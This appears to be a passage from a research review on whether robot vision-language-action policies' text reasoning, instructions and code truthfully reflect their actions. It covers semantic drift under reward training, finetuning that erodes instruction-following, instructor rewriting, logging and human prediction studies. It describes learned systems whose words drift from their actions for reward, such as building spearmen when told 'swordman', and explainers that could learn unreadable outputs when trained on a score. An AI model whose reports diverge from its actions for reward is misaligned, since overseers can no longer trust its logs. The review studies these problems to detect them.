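3. It gives GPT-4o the current plan, an image from the start of the episode and the predicted final image, and asks whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

On familiar tasks, the method succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. When the camera angle and background changed, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points ahead of the next best method. With ten candidates, the process took 347 milliseconds.

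All the tests took place in simulation, where the system could predict outcomes by running copies of the test environment. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and its predictions would be worse. GPT-4o can also misjudge an outcome, especially when an object is partly hidden.

The check can only choose from what the policy proposes. If each candidate has a 30% chance of reaching for the soup, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the policy almost always goes for the butter and reaches for the soup only 2% of the time, the chance is 18%. (This assumes that the candidates are independent.)

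The robot's movement will now usually match its text, but this doesn't show what caused the movement. The policy may have proposed reaching for the soup because of the plan, because of the user's instruction or because soup was common in its training data. The text explains only why the system picked one proposal over another, and only if the proposals differed. If all ten reached for the soup, the check didn't affect which object the robot took. To find out whether the policy itself uses the text, engineers would have to change the plan and examine the proposals before the check is applied.

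### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Writing text also slows the robot down. In the reasoning VLAs that *TacitVLA* (2026) examines, generating the text takes 53% to 70% of the time for each call to the model. The paper's own system succeeds about as often as a version that writes its reasoning, but runs as fast as one that doesn't. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) moves the chain-of-thought into continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network, and writes no text while the robot runs.

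Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is also too coarse for controlling movement, because one sentence has to cover many short bursts of action. Their policy instead computes up to two vectors for the next 16 actions. To make these vectors reusable, they train the policy so that a slowly updated copy of the network can also predict the right actions from them. This step, which they call self-verification, tests whether the vectors are useful for choosing actions, but not whether they stand for anything a person could name.

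On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, the policy's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. Most of the improvement came when objects had moved (39.3% against 26.8%) or the task had changed (37.1% against 24.8%), where many VLAs repeat memorised movements. On two real robots, it completed more subtasks than π0.5, by 40.4% on one and 26.3% on the other. However, the researchers didn't compare it with a version of the same policy that reasons in text, so these results don't show that reasoning in vectors works better than reasoning in words.

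When a policy reasons in vectors instead of text, people can at best read a plot of its reasoning. The researchers compress the vectors into a few dimensions and plot how they change during a run. In one test, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The plotted line started out like those from runs with the socks on the left and ended near those from runs with the socks on the right. This suggests that the vectors responded to the move, but the researchers could interpret the line only because they had comparison runs with known sock positions. People also can't correct such a policy by typing "the other socks" into its trace.

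One possible remedy is to translate the vectors back into text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) does this for language models rather than robots. A planner computes a series of vectors, and a separate decoder turns each group of them into a short piece of text, which the planner never receives. A robot built this way could act without waiting for the text. It could store its vectors and decode them only when someone asked for an explanation, which would at least be based on vectors the policy had used.

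A weakness of the decoded text is that it is a post-hoc explanation. Changing it can't change the action, because the text isn't fed back to the planner. The decoder can also leave out information that matters for the movement, or fill gaps with whatever usually appeared in its training text. If most recordings of a table involve cups, it might produce "pick up the cup" from a vector that is sending the arm to a bowl. Engineers could test for this by altering the vector until the decoded text changes from "cup" to "bowl", then checking whether the robot reaches for the bowl.

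## What happens to the words when the policy changes

Suppose engineers swap the instructions in enough scenes to conclude that "pick up the cup" makes their robot pick up the cup. That result applies to the networks they tested. The company may later train the robot further to raise its success rate, adapt it to a new kitchen, or replace the part that writes the instructions. The log will look much the same because the instructions will still be in ordinary English, but the link between the words and the movements may have changed. How it changes depends on which part the engineers trained and what the training rewarded.

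### When the instructor and executor train together

Jacob and colleagues give the clearest account of semantic drift, using a toy game with an instructor and an executor. Only the instructor sees the shape, which is either a triangle or a square, and it sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The pair earn a reward if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square.

Each of them has a single adjustable number. The instructor's number, θ_I, is the probability that it names the right button. The executor's number, θ_E, is the probability that it presses the button named in the message. Together they succeed with probability

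θ_I · θ_E + (1 − θ_I) · (1 − θ_E)

The first term covers the cases where the instructor and executor both use the words in the ordinary way, and the second covers the cases where both reverse them. If the instructor always sends "push blue" for a triangle and the executor always responds by pressing red, they succeed every time. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message, so it does not favor English over the reversed code.

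Which code they end up with depends on where they start. If training proceeds in very small steps, each number changes at a rate set by the other:

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½

dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

Here t is training time in arbitrary units. The executor moves towards the ordinary meaning only while the instructor names the right button more than half the time, and the instructor does so only while the executor follows the words more than half the time. Jacob and colleagues prove that if θ_I + θ_E is less than 1 at the start, training ends with the reversed code. This can happen even if the executor mostly follows the words at first, provided the instructor misuses them more often than the executor follows them.

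For example, let the instructor start at 0.2 and the executor at 0.7, which add up to 0.9. Solving the equations gives

θ_E(t) = ½ + ¼e^(−t) − (1/20)e^t

This reaches one half when e^(2t) = 5, so t = ½ ln 5, or about 0.8. After that, "push red" is more likely to make the executor press blue than red.

| Training time | Instructor names the right button | Executor presses the named button | Success |
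|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 10% | 16% | 77% |
| 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An engineer who monitored only the success rate would see it rise throughout, even when the meaning flips. If the instructor had started at 0.4 instead, the sum would have been 1.1, and training would have ended with ordinary English and the same perfect success rate.

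One safeguard is to stop training the executor, as in the Minecraft agent of Shu and colleagues. With θ_E fixed at 0.7, the instructor learns to name the right button every time, so the words keep their meaning. But the success rate can't exceed 70%, because the executor never gets better at following instructions. Engineers who want a better executor therefore have a reason to train both parts, even though the words may then change meaning.

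### Sharing one executor among several instructors

Jacob and colleagues' own remedy is to train one executor with several instructors, each of which has a different task. In the toy game, they add a second task with the opposite rule, so that a triangle now calls for blue and a square for red. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. This is correct for the first task and wrong for the second. The executor then changes at the rate

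dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂)

If both instructors start out the same, θ₁ − θ₂ is zero. The executor doesn't change at first, because a habit that misleads it in one task helps it equally in the other. Meanwhile, the instructors adapt to an executor that already follows the words most of the time. The first sends "push red" for triangles more often and the second less often. This makes θ₁ − θ₂ positive, and the executor then learns to follow the words more reliably. Its reliability starts at 0.7 and never drops below that, however badly the instructors began.

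The reversed code would still earn a perfect score in both tasks, so having several tasks doesn't remove the ambiguity. It means that the executor's initial understanding determines which code emerges, provided the instructors start out the same. If they start at 0.2 and 0.8, each is mostly wrong for its own task, and the same equations lead an executor that starts at 0.7 to the reversed code. Engineers can meet this condition by starting every instructor from the same copy.

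Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, the strategy game of Hu and colleagues. They started with an instructor and executor cloned from human games, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. For the multitask version, they made three sets of rules that differed in which units were strong against which others. Each set had its own instructor, and all three shared one executor. To look for drift, they also paired each trained executor with the original cloned instructor, which had learned the words only from people.

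| Executor | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the cloned instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from human games | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Trained jointly with one instructor | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Trained with three instructors | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The cloned instructor is also a worse strategist, so drift explains only part of the drop from 65.7% to 48.4%. It is fairer to compare executors that receive the same instructor's messages. The shared executor wins more often in that comparison, but it had also played three times as many games in total. When Jacob and colleagues gave the single-instructor pair three times as much training, its executor won 86.9% of games with its own instructor and 59.2% with the cloned one. So for the same total number of games, the single-instructor executor does better than the shared one when paired with the instructor it trained with, and about equally well with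 the cloned one. With three other instructors, which had learned under different rules, the shared executor kept an advantage of two to four percentage points.

Jacob and colleagues tested more directly whether the actions matched the words. They gave each executor sampled messages such as "build archer" and recorded which unit it trained. From the results they made a table showing, for each unit named, the probability that the executor built each unit. The off-diagonal entries are mismatches, so their total would be 0 for an executor that always built the named unit. The total was 2.98 for the jointly trained executor and 1.98 for the shared one, which was clearly better but still built the wrong unit fairly often. Jacob and colleagues give no total for the cloned executor, which had learned from people who sometimes ignored their instructions, so some of the mismatch may predate the training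 by reward.

The meaning of "swordman" changed the most. In this game, spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so an executor that builds a spearman when told to build a swordman tends to win a little more often. Training by reward reinforces that mistake. Similarly, if plates were easier to grasp than cups and the reward counted only the number of objects cleared, a household robot might start picking up a plate when told to "pick up the cup", because doing so would improve its score.

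Jacob and colleagues also describe earlier remedies for language drift that others developed for translation and dialogue systems. One ties the words to pictures during training. Another periodically trains a new student model on text from the model learning from rewards. Others add a training penalty or train populations of agents together.

### When only the executor changes

Companies often take a VLA that has learned from many robots and train it further on demonstrations from one workplace, while the instructor may stay unchanged. A word may then acquire a new meaning, but the greater danger is that it stops affecting what the robot does.

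Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, call this "VLA-to-VA degradation", because the language drops out of a vision-language-action model. Further training on a small set of similar scenes strengthens the vision shortcut, so the model can score higher on the usual tests while becoming less sensitive to the instruction.

To measure this, they built a benchmark called RoboTwin-IF. They trained several models on ordinary RoboTwin demonstrations, then tested them in scenes where more than one action was possible and the wording of the instruction was new.

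| What the instruction settles | Qwen-RobotManip | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four objects to lift | 79% | 44% | 20% |
| Whether to put one object beside or on top of another | 57% | 20% | 17% |
| How to put a microphone in a drawer, and sometimes with which arm | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Whether to press a stapler or move it | 90% | 92% | 14% |
| Whether to ring a bell, press a stapler or pick something up | 93% | 66% | 32% |

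In the first test, a robot that chose at random and never fumbled would succeed 25% of the time, so GR00T's 20% is no evidence that it used the object's name. The microphone scores are harder to interpret, because a robot could understand the instruction and still fail to open the drawer.

The change in these scores during training is the most useful result for anyone updating a robot. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model only on the RoboTwin demonstrations, its score on RoboTwin-IF soon passed π0.5's but then fell as training continued. Making 10% of the training data ordinary image-and-text tasks, such as locating objects, slowed the decline. When they also took 75% of the robot data from other simulators and similar real robots, the score kept rising and reached 75.8%, compared with 71.6% for the standard model.

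Adding recordings from other robots worked only because every robot's movements were expressed in the same way, relative to the camera. Without that common format, the mixed data reduced the score to zero. A team that adds other robots' recordings to its own without a common format could therefore get worse results.

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of the same problem in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. They trained a robot arm on demonstrations of putting a green mug on a plate, then told it to pick up a pink mug with both mugs on the table. It took the green one in 90% of trials. The model they started from could presumably tell pink from green, since it had learned from a vast number of images and captions.

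They argue that training on the demonstrations overwrote this knowledge. As evidence, they report that a model tested at intervals during training on questions about pictures lost 94% of its original accuracy within 10,000 steps. This doesn't prove that the robot could no longer distinguish the mugs, because a model can lose the ability to answer questions while still representing colours internally. The vision shortcut could also explain the robot's behaviour, since every demonstration had the same instruction.

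Their method, Anchor-Align, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_action + 0.05 · L_anchor + 0.02 · L_align

L_action measures how badly the model reproduces the demonstrated movements. For L_anchor, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same images and text, and the loss penalises differences between the trained model's internal representations and the copy's in every layer. For L_align, a program labels each demonstrated movement with its main direction, such as "up" or "left", much as in RT-H. The model must predict this word from the same image it uses to choose the movement. The robot doesn't write the word when it is running, so the method adds nothing to the log. It only makes the network's words and movements more likely to agree.

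With both terms, the robot picked up the pink mug in all 20 trials but put it on the plate in only 40%. In a cluttered scene with three possible targets, success rose from 40% to 85% with one model and from 45% to 70% with another.

On LIBERO-PRO, Dalal and colleagues separated the effects of the two terms and tested whether the direction words mattered:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 61.0% |
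| With the alignment term | 65.9% |
| With the anchoring term | 68.1% |
| With both | 71.9% |
| With both, but direction words shuffled | 61.4% |
| With both, but unrelated words such as "purple" | 63.3% |

Shuffling the words removed almost all of the benefit, even though the prediction task stayed equally informative because "right" now always stood for forward. This is good evidence that the words' ordinary meaning helps the robot, which gives engineers a practical reason to preserve that meaning. But preserving the original model isn't enough. When Dalal and colleagues froze it and trained only the part that produces movements, success fell to 43.1%. Even their full method succeeded only 22.6% of the time when objects had changed places, so the robot probably still relied heavily on memorised positions.

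In a two-level policy, the instructor's log can therefore become less informative even if the instructor doesn't change. For example, the instruction "Pick up the pink mug" might determine what the robot does before the executor's latest training but have no effect afterwards.

### When only the instructor changes

When engineers freeze the executor, each command keeps the same effect. But they can still train the instructor to find the commands that work best, even if a person would use different words for the task.

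*VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language model that rewrites the user's instruction. The model receives the instruction and the first camera image, and writes one short command that stays fixed for the whole run. During training, the model proposes a group of commands for the same scene, and the frozen VLA tries each of them. The model then becomes more likely to write the commands that earned more reward than the group's average.

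Some of the changes are easy to follow, such as "champagne glass" becoming "tall white glass" and "bread" becoming "brown round object". The VLA had learned from recordings of everyday household objects with short, repetitive instructions, so colours and shapes apparently guided it better than unusual names. On VL-Think, where the robot must recognise symbols such as road signs and weather icons, the rewritten commands raised average success from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA.

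Shodiev and colleagues checked 6,416 of the new commands against images of the scenes to see whether they still described the task. In 98.89%, the command referred to the same object and destination as the user's instruction, but only 62.98% kept the object's original name. The model that judged the commands was the one from which they had trained the instructor, so it may have shared some of the instructor's mistakes. The check also left out VL-Think, where the rewriting goes further. In VL-Think, the instructor may replace the name of an icon with "white card" and a position. The instructor has then already done the hardest part of the task, working out which card shows the right symbol, and the command does not show that step.

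Instructors can help executors they weren't trained with, which is some evidence that their commands aren't a private code between one instructor and one executor. In scenes with several objects, an instructor trained with OpenVLA raised π0's success rate from 20.6% to 29.7%, slightly more than an instructor trained with π0 itself did. An instructor trained in simulation also helped a different VLA on a real arm, which reached the right object in 38 of 50 trials, up from 26.

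Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained an instructor that can change its command during a run. They first used a model to describe each stage in videos of the robot, and trained the instructor to produce these descriptions. Then they used GPT-5.4 to write 16 variations of each sequence of descriptions, all with the same meaning. They ran the frozen VLA with each variation and trained the instructor on the ones that improved success the most over the user's original instruction.

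The instructor trained only on the narration learned its commands from descriptions of what the robot was doing. It improved success in the environments it had trained in, but in new ones it did worse than a general-purpose model with no such training. The instructor trained on successful sequences did better in both kinds of environment. So the most accurate description of a movement isn't necessarily the best command for producing it, and an instructor that learns from reward will learn to give the command that works.

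The search by Jeong and colleagues stays close to ordinary English because it includes only paraphrases. Without such a limit, an instructor trained with a frozen executor could learn to misuse words. GR00T N1.6, for example, chose the right one of two objects only 5% of the time when the instruction named a colour. An instructor trained by reward in those scenes would probably learn to name the wrong colour, because that would usually get the robot to the right object. Likewise, in the toy game, if the executor stays fixed at 0.3, the instructor learns to name the wrong button every time, and they succeed 70% of the time.

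Rewriting can also make the robot perform worse. Jeong and colleagues train a predictor that estimates from the first image whether the new commands will help, and the system rewrites the instruction only when the estimate is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 90% of the predictions for cases where rewriting did harm fall below it. In simulation, the system then rewrote the instruction in 9.3% of harmful cases, down from 38.9%. The 90% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those used to set the threshold.

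With the stricter threshold, the system kept the user's original instruction in 57.7% of simulated runs and wrote a changing series of commands in the rest. A reader of the log who doesn't know which mode was active could take an unchanged line to mean that the instructor had looked at every new image and found nothing to correct. The log should therefore record the mode. It should also record both the user's words and the rewritten command, because someone reading only "brown round object" can't tell whether the user asked for bread or a potato.

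### When behaviour changes during a run

A robot's behaviour can change considerably within a few seconds without retraining. Yuan and colleagues describe a robot sorting electronic products that picked up an object and dropped it twice, then succeeded on the third attempt. They saw similar retries in pouring, folding and wiping. Nobody programmed the robot to retry. They suggest that the model learned to do so from recordings of people making and correcting mistakes, and they note that the behaviour is difficult to measure.

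The executor made all three attempts under the same task instruction, so a log of instructions would contain one line. That line would be accurate, because the robot was trying to sort the object throughout. But the log would be the same whether the robot grasped the object cleanly or dropped it twice and then recovered, and someone deciding whether to trust the robot with glass would want to know which happened.

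Yuan and colleagues also built a version of their model that receives a short record of its own recent observations and movements. This raised the success rate on one set of simulated tasks from 73.2% to 84.7%. With the record, the same instruction and camera image can lead to different movements, depending on what the robot has just done. The real robot tends to hesitate at the start of a run, when the record is empty. A reader of the log would see an instruction with no movement after it and might wrongly conclude that the robot hadn't understood.

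How much of this a log can show depends largely on when the system issues a new instruction. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it and picks it up again:

| When a new line appears | System | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Once per run | Shodiev and colleagues | One line, as if nothing had happened |
| When the last step seems finished | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | "Pick up the cup" for longer than usual |
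| Every second | Hi Robot | "Pick up the cup" repeated, perhaps after a line about the next step |
| Every few steps | Jeong and colleagues | A new command, if the instructor detects the drop |
| At every step | RT-H | Movement phrases such as "close gripper" a second time |
| At each branch of a program | The cup program shown earlier | A second pass through the loop, if the program logs it |

More frequent instructions help only if the instructor responds to what has changed. Jeong and colleagues describe a robot that had correctly put a green cube in a blue bin before a person moved the cube back to the table. With the original instruction, the VLA picked it up again but put it in the orange bin. When the trained instructor wrote "Put the green block in the blue bin", the robot did so. This is a single example, but updating the command also helped on average in simulation, where success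 was 75.0% with changing commands and 71.3% with one rewritten command for the whole run.

In this example, the log from the original instruction would contain no sign that anyone touched the cube or that the robot then made a mistake. With the updated instruction, a reader could see that the robot returned to an object it had already put away, but not whether a person moved the cube or the robot dropped it.

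### What a change leaves behind in code

A reader can compare two versions of a program and see exactly which lines changed, but comparing a neural network before and after retraining gives only millions of slightly different weights.

This advantage doesn't extend to the functions the program calls. If the company retrains the network behind `segment("cup")` and it starts to include bowls, comparing the program's text before and after will show no change. This may mislead people more than an unchanged instruction to a retrained executor would, because they are used to relying on version histories for code, and an empty list of changes looks like proof that the robot will behave as before.

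### Checks after an update

The cases above call for different tests, since a robot can lose the meaning of one word while becoming better at its job overall.

To test the new executor, engineers can keep a copy of an instructor that took no part in the new training and run both the old and the new executor with it. In the toy game, the drifted executor succeeds every time with its own partner and never with an instructor that names the right button, so this test would expose the reversed code. A control with a random instructor helps show whether the executor is winning by itself. When Jacob and colleagues ran this control under one set of rules, the shared executor won 33.2% of games, compared with 88.3% when paired with an instructor trained under those rules, so the messages were contributing a great deal.

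A policy can score well overall while misreading individual words. In MiniRTS, the jointly trained executor did better than the cloned one even when paired with the cloned instructor, although its interpretation of "swordman" had drifted towards "spearman".

**The engineers should retest the words after each update.** They can repeat the swap test for each important noun and verb and collect the results in a table like the one for game units, which would show a mismatch if "cup" led the robot to a plate. This takes many trials, because even if a robot makes no mistakes with a word in 30 independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. Testing 20 words this way takes 600 trials, which is easy in simulation but takes several days on a real arm. A sensible compromise might be to run the whole table in simulation and repeat it on the robot for words where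 a mistake could hurt someone. The engineers should run these tests during training as well as at the end, because Yuan and colleagues' model followed instructions better partway through than it did later.

If only the instructor has changed, retesting the executor's vocabulary won't reveal a problem. The engineers need to check the new commands against the users' requests instead, preferably using human judges or a model unrelated to the instructor.

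Each line of the log should record the versions of the instructor, the executor and any functions that were running, including the networks inside those functions. Otherwise, an investigator who replays last month's instructions on today's robot may see it pick up the cup and wrongly conclude that it did so last month.

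## How well people understand and predict these policies

Even a log of every instruction and version number is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers test this by asking people to predict what a robot will do, find or repair a fault, or rate how clear and useful an explanation is.

The most direct test of whether people understand a robot's policy is to have them predict its actions, especially in new situations. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots and then asked them to predict the robots' actions in environments they hadn't seen. Asking people to fix a faulty program tests whether they can use their understanding, though they can also succeed by trial and error. Self-ratings are the easiest to collect, but people can feel confident and still predict wrongly. In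 the user study for *CoRI* (2025), a system that lets a robot announce its intentions, 16 people rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action."

A reader's score on a prediction test depends both on how well they understand the instructions and on whether the robot follows them. If a robot often goes for a different object from the one named, as π0.5 did on LIBERO-CF, even a reader who understands every instruction will often predict wrongly.

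### One policy in four formats

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) tested both prediction and ratings. Its 231 online participants watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each participant received the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, text generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program of if-else statements.

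Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for others. They then watched four eight-second clips, and after each one they chose the car's next series of actions from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them. Their score was

score = Σ c_after · δ_after − Σ c_before · δ_before

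where each sum runs over the four questions, δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone starts with two right and two wrong answers, all at a confidence of 0.6. Their first total is 0. With the explanation, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, which makes 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. The measure therefore rewards people for being confident only when they are right.

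People with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Combined scores were 2.5 points higher for people with the tree, and 1.4 points higher for people with the program, than for people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, and they found the program the hardest of the four formats to use.

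All four formats contained the same rules, but the relevant rule was probably harder to find in the text, which may explain why readers did worse with it. The tree was three levels deep, so a reader could reach the car's action by answering three questions, whereas a reader of the text first had to find the right sentence. Sentences may feel easy to understand because they are familiar, even when they are awkward to apply. *STL* (2023) reports a similar pattern for formal specifications of how a system should behave. Participants tended to prefer text to trees and formulas, although their performance did not differ significantly between the three.

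Participants with little computing experience did relatively better with the simplified text than more experienced participants did, by 2.2 points against the tree and 1.4 against the program. These differences can be read as cancelling most of the tree's overall lead and all of the program's. Some people without a programming background found the program discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless". However, only 46 of the 231 participants had any computing experience, or about a dozen per format, which is too few to estimate precisely how well experienced readers do with each one.

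Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) published a fuller account of the study in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. No explanation format significantly changed people's trust in the car. Watching it crash gave people a worse attitude towards it but didn't affect their predictions. In an earlier version, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), they suggested that a simulated car may not have felt risky enough for trust to matter. They also noted that people might come to prefer a different format after using it for longer.

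These results bear more directly on code policies, and on English summaries of them such as the one InterPReT shows its users, than on a robot's individual instructions. The texts in the study described the whole policy, while "pick up the cup" describes only the current step and needs no searching, so the results don't show that such instructions are hard to use. The policy in the study was also very small. A tree of this depth has at most eight outcomes, and a tree for a household robot might be far too large to follow.

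### Repairing a program

Trivedi and colleagues tested whether people could improve programs that LEAPS had found by searching for high reward. They chose suboptimal programs for three Karel tasks and asked people with a basic understanding of programming to read and edit them. Three edits raised the average reward by 97.1%, and five raised it by 125%.

The paper thanks three people by name for taking part. With so few, the result shows that such repairs are possible but is weak evidence of how many people could make them. Even if all three improved every program, plausibly as few as about a third of similar people could do the same. Having each person edit several programs doesn't make up for the small number of people, because one skilled programmer can account for much of the improvement.

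The percentages also depend on how badly the programs performed at first. The maximum reward is 1, so a program that starts at 0.8 can improve by at most 25%. For the average improvement to reach 125%, at least one program must have started at 0.44 or below. Some of the faults may therefore have been fairly easy to spot.

The test also didn't cover faults inside a function such as `segment("cup")`, which people can't find by reading the program.

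### Using language models in place of readers

Studies with programmers are slow and expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed an automatic measure called LINT. One language model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in everyday English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the program from the description alone. If π is the original program, E the explainer and R the reconstructor, the score is

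LINT(π) = B(π, R(E(π)))

where B measures how similarly the two programs behave, usually from 0 to 1. The system rebuilds each program five times and keeps the best result.

The explainer could dictate the program line by line instead of explaining it, so its prompt forbids line-by-line explanations and programming jargon. A third model checks for jargon, and if it finds any, the explainer has to try again.

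To validate LINT, Bashir and colleagues first tested it on programs known to differ in readability. They used ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as computing factorials, and ten programs for the same tasks that had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. LINT gave every ordinary program a score of 1 and every contest entry a score of 0.

They then tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The scores below are averages over 20 policies written by a search algorithm and 10 written by people.

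| Policies and measure of similarity | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the algorithm, same actions | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by the algorithm, same match results | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Written by people, same actions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as expected, to 0.732 for the most padded programs. Another policy picked at random from the same 20 chose the same action 73.3% of the time, because many actions in this game are routine. For the most padded programs, the description therefore predicted actions no better than a randomly picked policy did.

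No human readers took part in this validation. It shows that LINT detects deliberate obfuscation, which is much easier than ranking two unobfuscated programs by how well people understand them. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may have more information about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. It may also have less information than the reader about an unusual programming language, and would then give a clear program a low score.

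One of their examples shows how the models can succeed where a person would probably fail. The original program tells units to attack any enemy in range, but the explainer described this as remaining "idle" and serving as a defensive guard. Someone with only that English explanation would have expected the units to do nothing, yet the reconstructor still wrote the instruction to attack. Both models had a description of the programming language, which may have helped the reconstructor recover the original instruction.

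LINT has a further problem with robot programs, because a reconstructor could copy the call `segment("cup")` perfectly and the program would score highly even if nobody could predict what the network behind the call would select. The cup program that plans every grasp from an old image would also score well if the description preserved the bug, even if readers didn't notice it. LINT could still be an easy way to compare versions of a program during development. Bashir and colleagues warn against training a system to maximise the score, since the explainer might then learn to pass on the program in a form that people can't read.

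### Sharing what an agent has learned

In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) used written rules to train agents and then gave those rules to people. An agent first practises a task. A language model then compares the agent's best and worst attempts and writes a rule that separates them, such as "go south in red cells". The agent trains further, guided by this rule, and the cycle repeats.

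For agents that learn by reinforcement, the rule changes which next action the agent assumes when it updates its estimates of future reward:

a = argmax [ Q(s, a) + λ · log π_L(a | s) ]

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects after action a in state s. π_L(a | s) is the probability that a language model gives the action, given the rule, and λ sets the rule's influence. Experience can override a bad rule. For example, if the rule makes going north 100 times less probable than going south and λ is 0.1, the agent prefers north only if it expects at least 0.46 more reward from it.

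The researchers tested the results on people in three studies:

- **Mazes.** Fifty university students had to get through a maze in which coloured cells hinted at the best direction. Some had no help, some saw a map of the best moves in a similar maze, and some read a rule that an agent had learned there. Students with the rule needed the fewest steps and found their aid more useful than those with the map did.
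- **Rebuilding pictures.** Twenty people rebuilt simple pictures of coloured shapes from a language model's descriptions. They were faster and more accurate when the model had followed a learned rule about how to describe pictures.
- **Describing birds.** Twelve people described photographs of birds so that an image generator could recreate them. The six who had a learned rule wrote descriptions that produced significantly better matches for colour and species.

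In the maze result, the map contained the best move for every cell, but most of those moves were useless in a new maze. The rule, stated in words, kept the part that still applied. Similarly, one sentence about what a robot's movements have in common may be more useful to a person than a full record of them.

Here too, people did not always prefer what helped them perform better. Only 55% of the people rebuilding pictures preferred the descriptions that helped them more, while 10% found both kinds equally easy to follow. The rest preferred the original descriptions because they left more freedom.

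These people did a task themselves and didn't have to predict what an agent would do. A rule can be good advice without describing the agent that learned it. When the researchers had a language model navigate by the final rules alone, it never solved the maze within the time limit, so the agent's success depended on knowledge that the rules left out. Srivastava and colleagues also used this method to train a robot arm to lift a heavy paper bag, but the human studies didn't include that task.

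The method may also help words keep their ordinary meanings. In a small game, one agent used numbers to tell another which balls to pick up. Ordinary training led the pair to arbitrary codes, while training with rules led them to the code people prefer, in which "2" means ball 2. But when the researchers made the speaker use a scrambled code, the listener and its rules adapted to that code.

### Watching a robot with and without words

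A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which people predict a robot's behaviour with and without access to the policy's own instructions or code. In the closest match, *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot about to turn, pass someone or let a pedestrian cross. In some videos the robot gave no signal, and in others it leaned to one side, flashed lights, spoke or displayed text.

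| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

With six possible answers, 14% is no better than guessing. Yet people who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, which is a good reason not to substitute confidence ratings for a prediction test.

The figure for text is close to the best that a readable instruction could achieve, because the researchers wrote the messages themselves and a message such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly states the answer. A real policy's instructions can be vague, late or wrong. Trust rose much less than accuracy, from about 4.5 without a signal to just over 5 with text, and this increase could be due to chance.

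Conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot leaned left, lowered trust only slightly. If the same is true when a robot's movements stop matching its instructions, people watching may be too slow to become suspicious. But an arm reaching for the wrong object is a more obvious contradiction than a lean, so it might lower trust more.

People can also need to read much of a plan before they can identify its goal. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), ten people read a warehouse robot's plan step by step and tried to pick its goal from three options. When the system presented the most informative steps first, they could identify the goal early. With one simpler order they needed half the plan to do as well, and with another they needed almost all of it. An instruction log doesn't allow this reordering, because it lists steps as they happen.

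Other recent studies rely on self-reports, which do not show whether people's trust in the robot was deserved. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), explanations raised reported trust by 16.7% and reported understanding by 23.3% among 30 people who observed a mobile robot. Participants in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) gave higher ratings for understanding and trust to visual feedback about a robot's plan than to sound. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more.

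Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and accuracy in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, but participants read written plans and had no robot to watch. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. They earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Half of the language model's plans were wrong.

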